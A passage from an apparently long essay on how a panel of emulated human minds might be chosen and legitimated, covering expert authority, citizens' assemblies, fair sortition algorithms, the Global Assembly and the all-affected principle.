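The demographic objection also limits the case for a representative panel. Estlund considers the claim that rural people, or victims of injustice, should have more votes because they have special insight. He rejects this too, because the same experiences might also have distorted their judgement. So panel members couldn't claim a right to rule on the grounds that they knew better than the experts. They would need some other basis, such as fairness or a public mandate, which has its own difficulties.

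Estlund does not object in principle to some people, such as legislators and judges, having more power than other citizens. According to Landa and Pevnick (2019), representative democracy can itself put competent people in charge without facing the usual objections to epistocracy. Seven emulated experts could therefore hold power rightfully if the public had chosen them through an acceptable process. Their right to hold it would come from that choice, even if the public chose them for their expertise.

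### The case for putting competence first

Joseph Raz thinks that expertise can support authority more directly. Under his *normal justification thesis*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, someone normally has authority over a person if she would act better on the reasons that already apply to her by treating his directives as binding than by relying on her own judgement. Those reasons apply to her whoever is in charge. She should then let a directive replace her own weighing of the reasons it covers, rather than count it as one more reason. Raz calls this the *service conception*, because a rightful authority serves the people it directs.

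Suppose the manager of an AI laboratory doesn't want to kill anyone but can't tell which experiments are dangerous. If the emulated researchers can tell, and she would avoid disasters more reliably by following their orders, they seem to have authority over her on that subject by Raz's test. They could set safety limits, demand inspections and order shutdowns. They would have less authority over a rival researcher who judged the dangers as well as they did, and probably none over anyone's religion or marriage.

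Raz's view is fairly strong here, because most people can't judge the safety of an advanced AI system and would be foolish to insist on trying. But Himma, in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, denies that Raz's thesis shows a state to be morally legitimate. Viehoff, in *Authority and Expertise*, makes a more practical objection. He argues that an expert's authority has to make up for some weakness in the person subject to it, such as unreliable judgement, and that it fails if obeying the expert brings back much the same problem. The laboratory manager can't judge the experiments, and she probably can't judge whether the emulations are still honest or whether a scanning error has changed them. Unless someone else can check the emulations, deferring to them leaves her with much the same problem.

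Raz's test is also much less useful when people disagree about ends. The manager and the emulations both want to avoid a catastrophe, but a Buddhist monk and a utilitarian philosopher may disagree about what the next million years should contain. The philosopher can't claim to help the monk act on the monk's own reasons without first settling what those reasons are.

Jason Brennan argues in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* that it is wrong to force people to live under the decisions of incompetent voters, just as it would be wrong to force anyone to undergo surgery by an incompetent surgeon. He imagines three juries that convict a defendant. One paid no attention to the trial, another believed bizarre conspiracy theories, and the last convicted him because he was a Muslim. In his view, none of these verdicts deserves obedience, even if the defendant is guilty.

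Brennan derives the *competence principle* from such cases. Under this principle, when a body uses force to take away people's life, liberty or property, or to change their prospects significantly, competent and morally reasonable people must make the decision in a competent and reasonable way. Brennan concludes that unrestricted universal suffrage is unjust. He concedes that restricting the vote to competent citizens seems to fail Estlund's acceptability requirement, but considers this the lesser injustice.

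This is a strong argument against choosing templates for emulation without regard to ability. Someone who can't follow the evidence about AI shouldn't have the power to decide everyone's future, whatever demographic group they represent. But on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, Brennan agrees with Estlund that expertise alone doesn't give anyone a right to rule. His sister-in-law, a dietitian, knows better than he does what he should eat, but that doesn't entitle her to force a diet on him. His principle takes power away from incompetent people, but that doesn't mean the most competent may seize it.

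The principle also applies to each decision separately. A jury that reasons well in all its other cases still can't demand obedience to a careless verdict. A vetted group would therefore have to be competent each time it used force, and a brilliant moral philosopher may know nothing about electricity grids. Choosing whose minds to emulate is itself a decision that could change everyone's prospects. A selection committee that relied on weak evidence, such as life-satisfaction scores, would arguably violate the principle before scanning anybody. And if nobody is yet competent to settle what humanity should value for ever, the principle forbids anyone to impose an answer.

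Richard Arneson's view is the most permissive. He values democracy only as a means to good outcomes. In the version the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, institutions are legitimate to the extent that they come close to an ideal egalitarian distribution. Giving some people more political power than others doesn't make a government less legitimate if it brings society closer to that ideal. This view would permit emulating a small group, or even running a million copies of one person's mind, as long as no feasible alternative would do better. It would also condemn a panel that led the world into catastrophe, even if the panel had a flawless democratic mandate.

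This view is partly right, because a procedure that respected everyone but led to all their deaths would be a failure. But nobody has ever governed through emulations, so any forecast of the results would be mostly guesswork. A sensible follower of Arneson would also give great weight to irreversible mistakes, and so might prefer rulers who could be replaced, even if they seemed slightly less wise. The view also needs an agreed standard of good results. Arneson has one, but people who reject it would have little reason to accept rulers chosen to promote it.

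### Judges, central bankers and ship's captains

Democracies already hand important decisions to a few unelected experts. Brennan's examples of people who must be competent include judges, central bankers and ship's captains, and an advocate of a small vetted group could say that emulated experts would be no different. But the people affected by these experts' decisions usually have some way to challenge them, remove them or wait for them to leave.

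| Who decides | Can anyone appeal? | Can anyone remove them? | Can people outlive their rule? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A judge | Usually, to a higher court, and legislators can change the law | Yes, though often only for serious misconduct | Yes, through retirement or death |
| A central banker | Seldom directly, but legislators can change the bank's goals and powers | Yes, though often only for serious misconduct | Yes, since terms usually last a few years |
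| A ship's captain | Seldom during the voyage, but courts can examine it later | Yes, usually once the ship is in port | Yes, when the voyage ends |
| Emulations with open-ended power | Only if somebody can enforce the result | Only if somebody else controls the computers | Perhaps never |

Judges on a country's highest court are the hardest to challenge. Nobody can appeal from the US Supreme Court to another court, and its justices serve for life. But when they die or retire, elected politicians choose their successors, and the country can amend its constitution. A ship's captain has more immediate power than any judge, but only for the length of the voyage, and most of the passengers chose to be aboard.

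None of these people chooses the final goal, either. Judges apply laws that others wrote, central bankers typically pursue aims that legislators gave them, such as low inflation, and a captain may not take passengers to a different country because he thinks they would be happier there. These comparisons support giving emulated experts a limited job, such as checking AI systems against standards that a public body has set, but not letting them decide what kind of future humanity should have.

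A project could build similar checks for emulations, such as fixed terms and hardware controlled by somebody else. Appeals would have to go to people with different minds and no stake in the original decision, because appealing from one copy of a person to another would be much like asking the same judge to reconsider. If the emulations became powerful enough to ignore these checks, the comparison with judges and captains would no longer hold.

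### Acting without a mandate

The best argument for rule without permission is that there may be no time to ask. An example from Estlund seems to support this. After a plane crash, a flight attendant tells a passenger, Joe, to do as she says so that they can help the injured. It would be wrong for Joe to refuse. But if authority always depended on consent, refusing would free him from any duty to obey her. Estlund thinks this is absurd, and that she has authority over Joe even if he refuses.

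Her authority can still hold when she makes a modest mistake, though not a very serious one. If she sends Joe for bandages when he correctly thinks they should find water first, he should normally fetch the bandages.

Suppose the seven emulations learn on Monday that on Thursday a laboratory will start an AI that will almost certainly kill everyone, and that no government can act in time. Few people would want the emulations to do nothing just because they lacked a mandate. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* goes further and argues that Estlund's reasoning would bind people to expert procedures rather than democratic ones, since expert procedures are better at solving the problems that create the duty to consent. This is a difficulty for Estlund, because people could reasonably reject the experts under his own acceptability requirement.

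Fabienne Peter (2023), in *The Grounds of Political Legitimacy*, argues that legitimacy depends on more than respect for the citizens' will. Her example is an elected government that fails to protect people from climate change. She and Ross Mittiga have both discussed whether undemocratic decisions could be legitimate when the threat to life is enormous, the evidence about what to do is strong, and the democratic process is failing.

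The seven emulations could meet all three conditions on Monday, but they would need strong evidence about this particular AI, and evidence that stopping it would help. A general belief that advanced AI is dangerous wouldn't be enough, nor would impatience with a parliament that had reached a different conclusion.

If they meet the conditions, they may stop the launch with the least force that will work, and they should publish their evidence immediately. This requires permission to act, but not a general right to be obeyed. Similarly, a passer-by is right to drag a stranger out of the path of a car, but doing so doesn't entitle the passer-by to decide where the stranger goes next.

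The permission to decide for everyone in an emergency comes from the lack of time to consult anyone, so it should end when consultation becomes possible, even if the danger continues. If national legislatures could meet within two weeks and an international body within three months, the emulations should answer to the legislatures after two weeks and hand over control after three months. An emergency therefore can't justify something like Turchin's "AI Nanny", because the danger that someone will build a superintelligence might last for decades, which is long enough to ask people whether they want an AI Nanny.

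It is harder to say what should happen if people consider the evidence and tell the emulations to stand down while the laboratory prepares to try again. Arneson's view seems to support defiance if the emulations are right. One could also argue that anyone may block this one launch, because no government may stake billions of lives on a gamble those people never accepted. But a group that wanted to keep power would say the same thing, and outsiders might be unable to tell the difference. At most, this argument would excuse blocking the launch itself, and the emulations would have to submit to independent judgement afterwards. Even then, a mistake by the emulations could destroy any chance of public control.

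A project that takes years to prepare also can't honestly claim that it had no time to ask for public approval. Even the fast schedule in the 2026 memo on emulation allows enough time to seek some kind of approval, though very little to build a world institution. An airline trains and appoints its flight attendants before take-off, under rules that passengers could have looked up. An emulation project could similarly publish its emergency powers in advance, with the conditions for using them, a time limit, and the name of someone outside the project who can end them.

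Being wiser or more trustworthy doesn't give anyone the right to settle humanity's values. There is no deadline for deciding what a good future would contain, and people have managed for thousands of years without agreeing. Locking in one group's answer would close a question that preventing extinction leaves open. A flight attendant's training qualifies her to direct an evacuation, but not to decide where the survivors should live or what they should believe. Even her authority over the evacuation would end if she made a serious enough mistake, and a permanent mistake about humanity's values would be one of the most serious imaginable.

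Stopping the dangerous AI might still require some choices about values. If the only way to stop it were to launch another AI, that AI would need goals of its own, and the emulations would have to choose them in a hurry. They should pick goals that settle as little as possible, such as keeping people alive and blocking similar launches. Even these goals might put safety ahead of privacy for a while, which some people could reasonably reject, so the emulations should make sure that a later body with a proper mandate has real power to change the goals or switch the system off.

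## How would a representative panel be drawn, and would it speak for everyone else?

A project that promised to emulate a representative panel would have to explain whether "representative" meant that the panel resembled the population or that the population had chosen it. Two hundred people could match the world's population by age, sex and region without anyone having asked them to decide anything, and a president elected by sixty million voters could resemble hardly any of them.

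### Resembling people, serving them and having their permission

Most work on this question starts from the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who distinguished four senses of "representation" in 1967. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains, *descriptive* representatives resemble the people they represent or share their experiences. *Substantive* representatives act in people's interests. *Symbolic* representatives stand for people much as a monarch does, which works only while people accept them. *Formalistic* representation concerns how someone got the position (authorisation) and whether people can punish or remove her (accountability).

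Suppose a lottery picks a nurse from Lagos. She resembles many other Nigerians, which is why the organisers wanted someone like her. Whether she serves those Nigerians' interests will depend on what she does after the scan. Nobody in Lagos authorised her to decide anything, and nobody there can remove her. Pitkin thought people should choose representatives for what they do, and she objected that descriptive representation leaves no room for accountability, because people can answer for their actions but not for who they are.

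Jane Mansbridge, another political theorist, relies less on punishment, because it often doesn't work. People can instead choose someone who already wants what they want. Mansbridge calls such representatives "gyroscopic", since they steer by their own thoughts and experience. This would suit emulations, which might be very hard to punish, but the same reasoning is behind the plan for a small vetted group. The two plans differ over whose aims the emulations should share, and five kind and honest AI researchers probably have more aims in common with other AI researchers than with Nigerian nurses.

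Mansbridge considers resemblance valuable only in certain circumstances, such as when people have interests they haven't yet worked out or put into words. Emulation fits that description fairly well, since hardly anyone has a settled opinion on how many copies of one person should exist. Candidates can't campaign on questions nobody has thought of, but a subsistence farmer on the panel can respond from experience when those questions come up.

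A panel member who resembles a group may still not speak for everyone in it. Iris Marion Young warned that a Latino representative might speak for straight Latinos at the expense of gay ones. Each member of a world panel of two hundred would represent about forty million people, so the same problem could easily arise there.

### Elections and lotteries

An election is the most familiar way to give permission. But the candidates tend to be people who want power and are good at campaigning, which are odd qualities to select for in someone who could be copied a million times. Voters control politicians mainly by threatening not to re-elect them, and that threat disappears after the first election if nobody can switch off the elected emulation.

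Some people see freedom from re-election as an advantage. In *Citizens’ Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy*, Procaccia says that politicians "grow a spine" once they decide not to run again, and compares a citizens' assembly to a legislature whose members have all agreed to serve only one term. The comparison depends on the term ending, because assembly members can speak freely knowing they will soon go home. Emulations with open-ended power would also have nobody to please, but they would have no ordinary life to return to.

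The alternative is *sortition*, choosing decision-makers by lottery. In a pure lottery every adult has the same chance, and nobody can buy a place or talk their way into one. However, a small sample can easily be lopsided. If a hundred people are drawn at random, there is about a 3.5% chance that fewer than 40 or more than 60 will be women. A more serious problem is that most people who win a place turn it down. Organisers therefore nearly always add quotas.

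### From the invitation to the final draw

*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure. Organisers invite thousands of people at random, and typically 2 to 5% volunteer. Some groups, such as college graduates, are overrepresented among the volunteers, so the organisers set a quota for each trait they care about. A panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women, for example, with similar ranges for age groups and levels of education. A computer then draws a panel that meets all the quotas.

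The last step is hard because many different lotteries can satisfy the same quotas, and some are much less fair than others. Suppose seven people volunteer for a two-person panel that must include one graduate and one non-graduate, and one person from a city and one from a village. Four of the volunteers are city graduates, and the other three are a village non-graduate, a village graduate and a city non-graduate. A city graduate can serve only with the village non-graduate, and the village graduate and the city non-graduate can serve only with each other.

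If the organisers toss a coin between those two kinds of panel, each city graduate has a 12.5% chance of serving, while the village graduate and the city non-graduate each have 50%. If they instead choose the first kind of panel 80% of the time, all six each have a 20% chance and the village non-graduate has 80%. The chances are still unequal, but no lottery that meets the quotas can give everyone more than 20%.

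Flanigan and colleagues wrote an algorithm, LEXIMIN, that finds this kind of solution for real panels. It makes the lowest individual chance of selection as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. Since a real pool allows too many panels to list, the algorithm starts with a few that meet the quotas and finds the fairest lottery over them. It then searches for another panel that would make the lottery fairer, adds it, and repeats until none would help. Finally, it draws one panel from the lottery.

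The researchers compared LEXIMIN with an older, widely used method on data from ten real assemblies in Europe and North America. In nine of them, the older method gave some volunteers almost no chance of serving, usually people whose traits were overrepresented in the pool. In the largest pool, 1,727 people had volunteered for 110 places, so an equal chance would have been 6.4%. The volunteer least likely to be chosen had a chance of at most 0.03% under the older method and 2.6% under LEXIMIN. Across the ten assemblies, the lowest chance under LEXIMIN was between 26% and 65% of an equal chance.

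People can also watch the draw. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers converted LEXIMIN's output into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999, and used lottery machines to draw the three digits. A volunteer who was on 47 of the panels could see that she had a 4.7% chance of being selected. Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia (2021) found in *Fair Sortition Made Transparent* that such lotteries can stay fair on data from other real assemblies too. An emulation project would have good reason to copy this, because many people would suspect the project of rigging the draw.

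This fairness applies only among volunteers. A critic on the blog Equality by Lot (*Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations*, 2021) complains that the pool of volunteers is usually very unrepresentative and that quotas only "supposedly" compensate. The complaint is reasonable even for ordinary assemblies, since a panel can have the right number of young men without those men being typical.

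Self-selection would be a far more serious problem for emulation, because so few people would agree to a fatal scan. If one person in 10,000 agreed, a project would have to invite 50 million people to get a pool of 5,000. Quotas could make the panel match the world by age, sex and region, but they couldn't correct for whatever made all 5,000 willing.

### The Global Assembly

The nearest precedent for a world panel is the Global Assembly of 2021, in which 100 people met online to discuss the climate and ecological crisis. Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023) evaluated it in detail in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*. An algorithm first picked 100 points on the map, favouring places where more people live. China and India got 18 points each, the United States got five, and 49 countries got at least one. A community organisation near each point then recruited a handful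 of candidates, 675 in all. A second lottery chose one candidate per point so that the group roughly matched the world by sex, age, education and attitude to climate change.

The result looked much more like humanity than most international meetings do. According to UNA-UK, a charity that supports the United Nations, 70% of the members earned ten dollars a day or less. But the draw was less random than one would expect from the algorithm. The pandemic made door-to-door recruitment impossible in many places, and one Latin American recruiter thought it was too dangerous to approach strangers in the street. Some recruiters instead recruited friends, colleagues and relatives of people they knew, although the rules required at least two degrees of separation.

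The members spoke at least 13 languages, and 64% needed a translator. One member who understood Hindi noticed that another member hadn't expressed the opinions her translator was giving. Others felt intimidated because they didn't speak English. Members also tended to treat the facilitators as teachers and one another as classmates, so they learned a lot but argued less than the organisers had hoped.

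Curato and colleagues conclude that the members had diverse backgrounds but expressed a less diverse range of views. About a third had said they did not think climate change was a global crisis, yet nobody argued for climate denial in the discussions. Radical criticism of capitalism was also missing. This may be because a committee of experts had chosen the evidence and prioritized measures possible within five years. Operators of an emulated panel would have much more influence than that committee, because they could control everything the members saw and heard.

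The assembly's declaration had little apparent effect on governments. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), the organisers presented it at COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow, and also hoped to encourage citizens to act and to demonstrate a new way of governing. The evaluation found that the project changed some members' lives and attracted attention but struggled to influence negotiations. In *The Core Assembly*, the Global Assembly's organisers said they hoped to hold a future assembly with 1,000 members.

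When the next Global Citizens' Assembly was launched in September 2024, the campaign group Democracy Without Borders reported a plan for 300 members, whom Brazil's government would place "at the heart of COP30". Instead, 105 people met online from January to March 2026, after COP30 was over, to discuss food and climate change. *The Civic Assembly*, the assembly's own account, explains that the new lottery capped the number of places for each country and region, required at least 60 countries, and gave people in the most climate-vulnerable countries a slightly better chance. The organisers had decided that people with more to lose deserved extra places. That choice is defensible, but it gives up some equality, and there is no neutral formula for how much to give up.

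After 42 hours of discussion, the members agreed on 22 recommendations, each with at least 85% support. Rich Wilson of the Iswe Foundation, which helped launch the project, describes it in *How 105 citizens helped shape the world’s food and climate agenda* (Democracy Without Borders, 2026). He reports that support for protecting forests while phasing down industrial animal farming shifted by 29 percentage points during the discussions. He sees this as proof that people "get there by themselves" if they have time and evidence. He may be right, but an assembly with different speakers might have reached different conclusions, and one assembly isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Wilson also says governments will now decide whether to listen.

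### How large would the panel have to be?

If a group makes up a share *p* of the population, a randomly chosen panel member has probability 1 − *p* of not belonging to it. The probability that none of the *n* members belongs to it is therefore (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Group's share of the population | Chance of no member among 5 | Among 100 | Among 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 59% | 0.003% | Almost zero |
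| 1% | 95% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 90% | 61% |

A randomly drawn panel needs about 3/*p* places to have a 95% chance of including at least one member of a group that makes up a fraction *p* of humanity. That is roughly 30 places for a tenth of humanity and 300 for a hundredth. One percent of the world is more than 80 million people, about the population of Germany, and a panel of five drawn by fair lottery would nearly always miss a group of that size. A panel of five people from the same profession would probably miss such groups even more often.

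The Global Assembly shows how arbitrary a random draw can be for smaller groups. Belgium and Haiti each have about 0.15% of the world's people, so each has an 86% chance of being left out when 100 places are drawn at random. In 2021 Belgium got a place and Haiti didn't, although Haiti is among the countries that climate change affects most.

Quotas can prevent this for any group the organisers think of. Size matters most for groups defined by traits nobody thinks of, like the "conjectural" biases in Estlund's argument against rule by experts. A random panel of 500 will contain roughly the right share of people with a trait that no one has measured, as long as the trait doesn't affect who volunteers. But if people in a 1% group are half as likely as others to volunteer, the panel would miss them entirely about 8% of the time, rather than 0.7%.

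A place on the panel also doesn't guarantee influence. A group that makes up 1% of the population can expect five places out of 500. If the panel decides by simple majority, the other 495 members can outvote those five on everything, and the same could happen to almost any other minority on the panel.

There are practical reasons to keep a panel small. In *Global assemblies*, the Global Citizens' Assembly says it seats only about 100 people because smaller groups have better conversations. This isn't a very strong reason, since the 2021 assembly did most of its talking in groups of four to six, and 500 people could do the same. Hardware would be a bigger obstacle. If an early emulation needs tens of thousands of AI chips, which is the estimate in the 2026 memo on emulation, 500 emulations would need at least five million. The first project able to emulate anyone might be able to afford to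 emulate five people, but nowhere near 500.

### Why should everyone else accept the panel's decision?

The philosopher Cristina Lafont gives the best-known objection in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). She argues that *mini-publics*, bodies of ordinary people who deliberate on behalf of a larger public, should not make binding decisions. Advocates often say that a mini-public both mirrors the population and filters out ill-informed opinions. Lafont points out that the filtering makes it less representative, because its members change their minds as they deliberate and the rest of the public doesn't. Making their conclusion law would require what Lafont calls *blind deference*: everyone else would have to obey a judgement they don't share, for reasons they may never have considered.

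Lafont argues that panels are seldom unanimous, so you can't tell whether you would have joined the majority or the minority. An advocate therefore can't defend a panel's conclusion by saying that you would have reached it too if you had been there. You also can't vote the members out. Lafont would still use mini-publics to alert the public to a problem or challenge a popular opinion, so that they influence decisions by persuading people.

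The 2026 food assembly closely fits her description. A Ugandan farmer who didn't take part has no particular reason to adopt a view that many members reached only after 42 hours of discussion. The assembly's reasons might convince her if it publishes them, but she would have to defer if it had the power to ban her cattle.

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist, defends lotteries in *Open Democracy* (2020). She argues that voters can give authority to an institution without electing its particular members. A majority could approve an institution whose members are chosen by lottery, with everyone having an equal chance to serve. Landemore would also have the institution publish its discussions and let outsiders make proposals and call referendums. People defer much less blindly if they can follow the arguments and overrule the result.

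Governments have given similar panels real influence while leaving the final decision to the public. British Columbia chose 160 citizens, mostly by lottery, to design a new voting system, and put their proposal to a referendum in 2005. It failed with nearly 58% of the vote, short of the 60% it needed. In Ireland, citizens' assemblies helped to legalise same-sex marriage and abortion, each after a referendum.

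Alexander Guerrero disputes the other half of Lafont's comparison. In the paper *Against Elections* (2014) and the book *Lottocracy* (2024), he argues that most voters know too little about what politicians do to hold them to account, which lets powerful interests capture elected officials. If he is right, deferring to elected politicians is about as blind as deferring to a panel. In the paper, he proposes replacing the general legislature with many smaller ones, each dealing with a single subject. Each would have 300 members chosen by lottery for three-year terms, with 100 leaving each year.

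Guerrero is probably right that elections provide less control than Lafont supposes, but even badly informed voters can throw out a government that has obviously ruined the country, and nobody could remove a panel with unlimited power. Landemore has the better reply, because she gives the public a way to approve the panel and reject its decisions. But a world panel would need a world public able to do both. There is no global referendum, and if national governments voted instead, many of them would lack a democratic mandate. The 2021 assembly had no public authorisation. Civil society groups started it, and a committee of experts wrote the question.

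Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign backed by the Global Citizens' Assembly, is trying to make citizens' deliberation part of international AI governance. That might eventually give a panel an officially recognised role. But people who distrust their governments may not trust the panel either. Welp (2026) argues in *Why citizens' assemblies can't tackle populism* that mini-publics don't restore trust, so a project shouldn't assume that a fair lottery will win over its opponents.

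### What emulation changes

Members of an ordinary assembly go home and live under the rules they recommended, but emulated members would not. From the day of the scan, every panel member would be an emulation, and almost nobody else in the world would be. As emulations, they would have their own interests in how much electricity goes to computers, for instance, or whether the law treats deleting someone as murder. A panel could match the population on twenty other traits and still differ from it completely on this one, which may matter most to its members.

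The scan also fixes the membership at a particular date. Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, compared with 94% in 2021. A representative panel of a hundred Americans scanned in 1958 would have started with about four members who approved. Some of the others would presumably have changed their minds, but much of the change in the country came from younger people replacing older ones, and that wouldn't happen on the panel. At present birth rates, well over a third of the people alive thirty years after a scan would have been born after it.

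Meanwhile, the panel would drift away from the public. At five times human speed, its members could get through the food assembly's 42 hours in less than nine. After one calendar year they would have lived together for five, and they might have a shared language and private jokes. Operators could undo this drift by restoring everyone to the day of the scan, but the members would then forget everything they had learned, and they would again resemble the public of an increasingly distant date. The same copies therefore can't both be well informed and think as the public did on scan day.

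Copying offers a partial answer to Lafont. A project could run the same panel ten times, with different speakers and discussion groups, and publish how often it reached the same conclusion. If all ten runs agreed, a sceptic would have better evidence that the result didn't depend on one persuasive speaker. If they split six to four, nobody should treat the result as the considered will of humanity. To learn what a different set of volunteers would have decided, the project would need to scan a second panel. And people who accepted the result would still be accepting a forecast of their own opinion, which is a weaker basis for authority than their actual agreement.

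The usual way to correct a panel that has drifted is to replace its members. Guerrero's legislature of 300 would need a hundred new people a year, which costs little more than salaries when the members are biological. If the members were emulations made by destructive scanning, replacing them would end a hundred biological lives a year. A project that couldn't justify this would have to give the panel a short mandate that lapsed unless the public renewed it.

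## Who would be left out, and what would they be owed?

A panel of 500 would leave out nearly all of the world's eight billion people, but most adults could have entered the lottery. Some people would have no chance of a place no matter how the project chose its templates, and they would still be subject to what the emulations decided.

### Who can't get in

| Who | What keeps them out | Could a panel include them? |
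| --- | --- | --- |
| People who refuse the scan | Religion, family duties or a wish to stay alive | No, unless it also seats people who haven't been scanned |
| People with a psychiatric diagnosis or brain injury | Screening rules | Often, if they can understand what they are agreeing to |
| Children | They can't consent to a fatal procedure | No |
| People in countries without access | Cost, distance, and local law | Usually, if the project pays and their government allows it |
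| People not yet born | They have no brain to scan | No, though a later panel could |
| Animals | They can't deliberate or consent | No |

A scan that killed the person would exclude far more living adults than any selection rule a committee wrote. Many religious believers and most parents of small children would be left out, whether the project chose a representative panel or a few vetted experts. A harmless scan would let many of them take part, but not those who object to being copied at all.

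A panel could do more for people with psychiatric diagnoses. The exclusions that Feygin and colleagues propose would bar tens of millions of people, whatever their current health. These people have a particular stake in the outcome, because an emulation society would have to decide which unusual minds its operators may "correct". A panel could admit anyone who understood the scan and could follow the discussion, but that would still leave out people with advanced dementia.

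Poor access is the easiest problem to fix. A project could pay for a volunteer's journey to a distant laboratory whether it was recruiting vetted experts or a representative panel. It couldn't do much about a government that treated the scan as assisted suicide, or one that let only loyal citizens travel.

Children and animals would need someone else to speak for them. Bostrom and Shulman's list of tentative principles for living alongside digital people, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), notes that infants and most animals cannot argue for their own interests. It also suggests giving the dead some consideration, perhaps more than 1% of humanity's share of future resources, because the living could still carry out their wishes.

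### The all-affected principle

A maxim of Roman law holds that what touches all must be approved by all. Warren (2017) explains in *The All Affected Interests Principle* that democratic theorists have taken up the idea because people want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. The modern version, as Fung and Gray (2024) put it in *The All-Affected Principle*, is that if a collective decision affects you, you should be able to influence it.

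The political philosopher Robert Goodin showed in 2007 that the principle of giving a vote to everyone affected by a decision is harder to apply than it sounds. Suppose the emulations have to build a computing centre either beside a lake in Finland or in a Chilean desert. If they choose Finland, the decision changes life only around the lake, so it seems that only the Finns should have voted. The same reasoning would give only the Chileans a vote if they choose Chile, so nobody could know who was entitled to vote until the vote was over.

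Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any of the options could affect. But money or time spent on one thing could always have gone to something else, so nearly every decision could affect nearly everyone. Goodin accepts this and would, in principle, give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". He admits that this is impractical and suggests looking for the nearest workable arrangement.

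Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, agrees that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but thinks it makes the principle useless for its original purpose of drawing boundaries between electorates, because it leaves no boundaries to draw. Goodin's reading also gives no guidance for when a world vote is impossible, since a national vote isn't necessarily the next best option.

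This objection matters less for emulation than for most political decisions. If the emulations will oversee AI everywhere, their selection affects everyone, so there is no boundary to draw. A rival rule, the *all-subjected principle*, gives a say to everyone whom a law binds. Lagerspetz's example is the French revolutionary Olympe de Gouges, who argued that if women could go to the scaffold, they should be able to enter the legislature. Emulations that could close any laboratory in the world would claim authority over everyone, so both principles would give every competent adult a say.

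Even if those left out were owed a vote, they might not get one. Goodin notes in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that people who have the vote tend to resist sharing it. Britain's middle classes, for example, lost much of their interest in reform once they could vote. Emulations that held power might be just as reluctant to share it, whether they had been vetted by a committee or drawn by lottery.

### People who don't exist yet

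Future people are a more serious problem for the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should take part in it. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, sets out the argument that because our political decisions affect future people and we have no way to include them, the principle is wrong, or at least asks for the impossible.

Lagerspetz avoids this conclusion by limiting the principle to competent adults who can take part in politics now. On this view, appointing someone to speak for the unborn may improve decisions, but it doesn't let the unborn participate, because they can't authorise that person. The restriction keeps the principle consistent, but it excludes what could be by far the largest group.

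Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren proposed reserving seats in legislatures for representatives of posterity, an idea that Andrew Dobson later took up. They compared these representatives to trustees who look after an estate for unborn descendants. Tännsjö replies that political representatives must answer to the people they represent, and that representatives of posterity could never do so.

The comparison with an estate also fails because a trustee for the people of 2400 would have to guess what they would value. An estate's trustee has a document that sets out the aims, and a court can dismiss him if he ignores them. One sincere trustee for the future might want a trillion happy emulations, while another might want a quiet planet covered in forest. Each would mostly represent their own values, so choosing the trustee would raise much the same problems as choosing whom to emulate.

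Tännsjö's own solution is to deny that ordinary political decisions affect distant generations at all. Major policies change whom people marry and when they have children. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that three centuries after a community chose one policy over another, it might contain nobody who would also have been born under the other policy. A woman born in 2400 therefore can't complain that a different policy would have given her a better life, because under that policy she would never have existed. By the same reasoning, Tännsjö thinks that even storing nuclear waste carelessly, though wrong, doesn't harm any particular future person whose life is still worth living.

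This argument works better for ordinary governments than for emulations. The politicians who approved the waste dump will be dead long before 2400, but an emulated government might still be in office. If it forbids a thirty-year-old woman to open a school in 2430, her existence doesn't depend on that order, so the order harms her in the ordinary sense. By then she is also a competent adult with the same claim to a say as anyone alive today.

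The best way to respect the claim of someone not yet born is to leave decisions open for her to vote on. A short mandate that the public had to renew would do this, as long as everyone who had grown up since the last renewal could vote. It would also help today's children. Bostrom and Shulman similarly advise against making too many specific permanent choices early, especially changes that could remove people's will to reverse them.

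Trustees would still be useful with a narrower power, such as delaying any irreversible decision for ten years. A trustee would only need to know that the people of 2400 would probably rather have a choice, not what they would want. A court could also check whether a decision was irreversible much more easily than whether it reflected the wishes of people who don't exist yet.

### What an excluded person could ask for

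People who are left out might make quite different claims:

- an equal say in the decision
- equal weight for their interests, whoever decides
- a veto over some outcomes
- a share of the benefits
- freedom to live apart from the new order

A baby can't use a vote, but a good government can give her interests as much weight as anyone else's. Animals are in a similar position. A ban on factory farming would help a cow a great deal, but a representative who spoke for her and lost every vote would not.

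Warren argues in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All Affected Principle* that everyone should have certain powers equally, such as the rights to vote and speak. But claims to be included in particular decisions should be proportional to the essential interests at stake, meaning those people need to direct and develop their own lives. On this view, someone the emulations want to scan by force has a stronger claim to be heard on forced scanning than someone who is merely curious about it.

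Some theorists would build this into the voting system. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss giving people votes in proportion to how much a decision affects them. They also discuss Goodin and Ana Tanasoca's proposal to give everyone the same total voting power and let them divide it among decisions as they like.

Weighting votes by stakes would do little for a small minority, and so would letting people concentrate their votes on the decisions they care about most. If a group makes up 1% of voters and votes are weighted by stakes, each member would need more than 99 times as much at stake as each other voter for the group to have a majority. If everyone instead had twenty votes to divide among twenty decisions, and the minority put all of theirs into one while everyone else spread theirs evenly, the minority would cast about 17% of the votes on that decision. A minority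 that would be seriously harmed by losing needs a veto or a guaranteed right.

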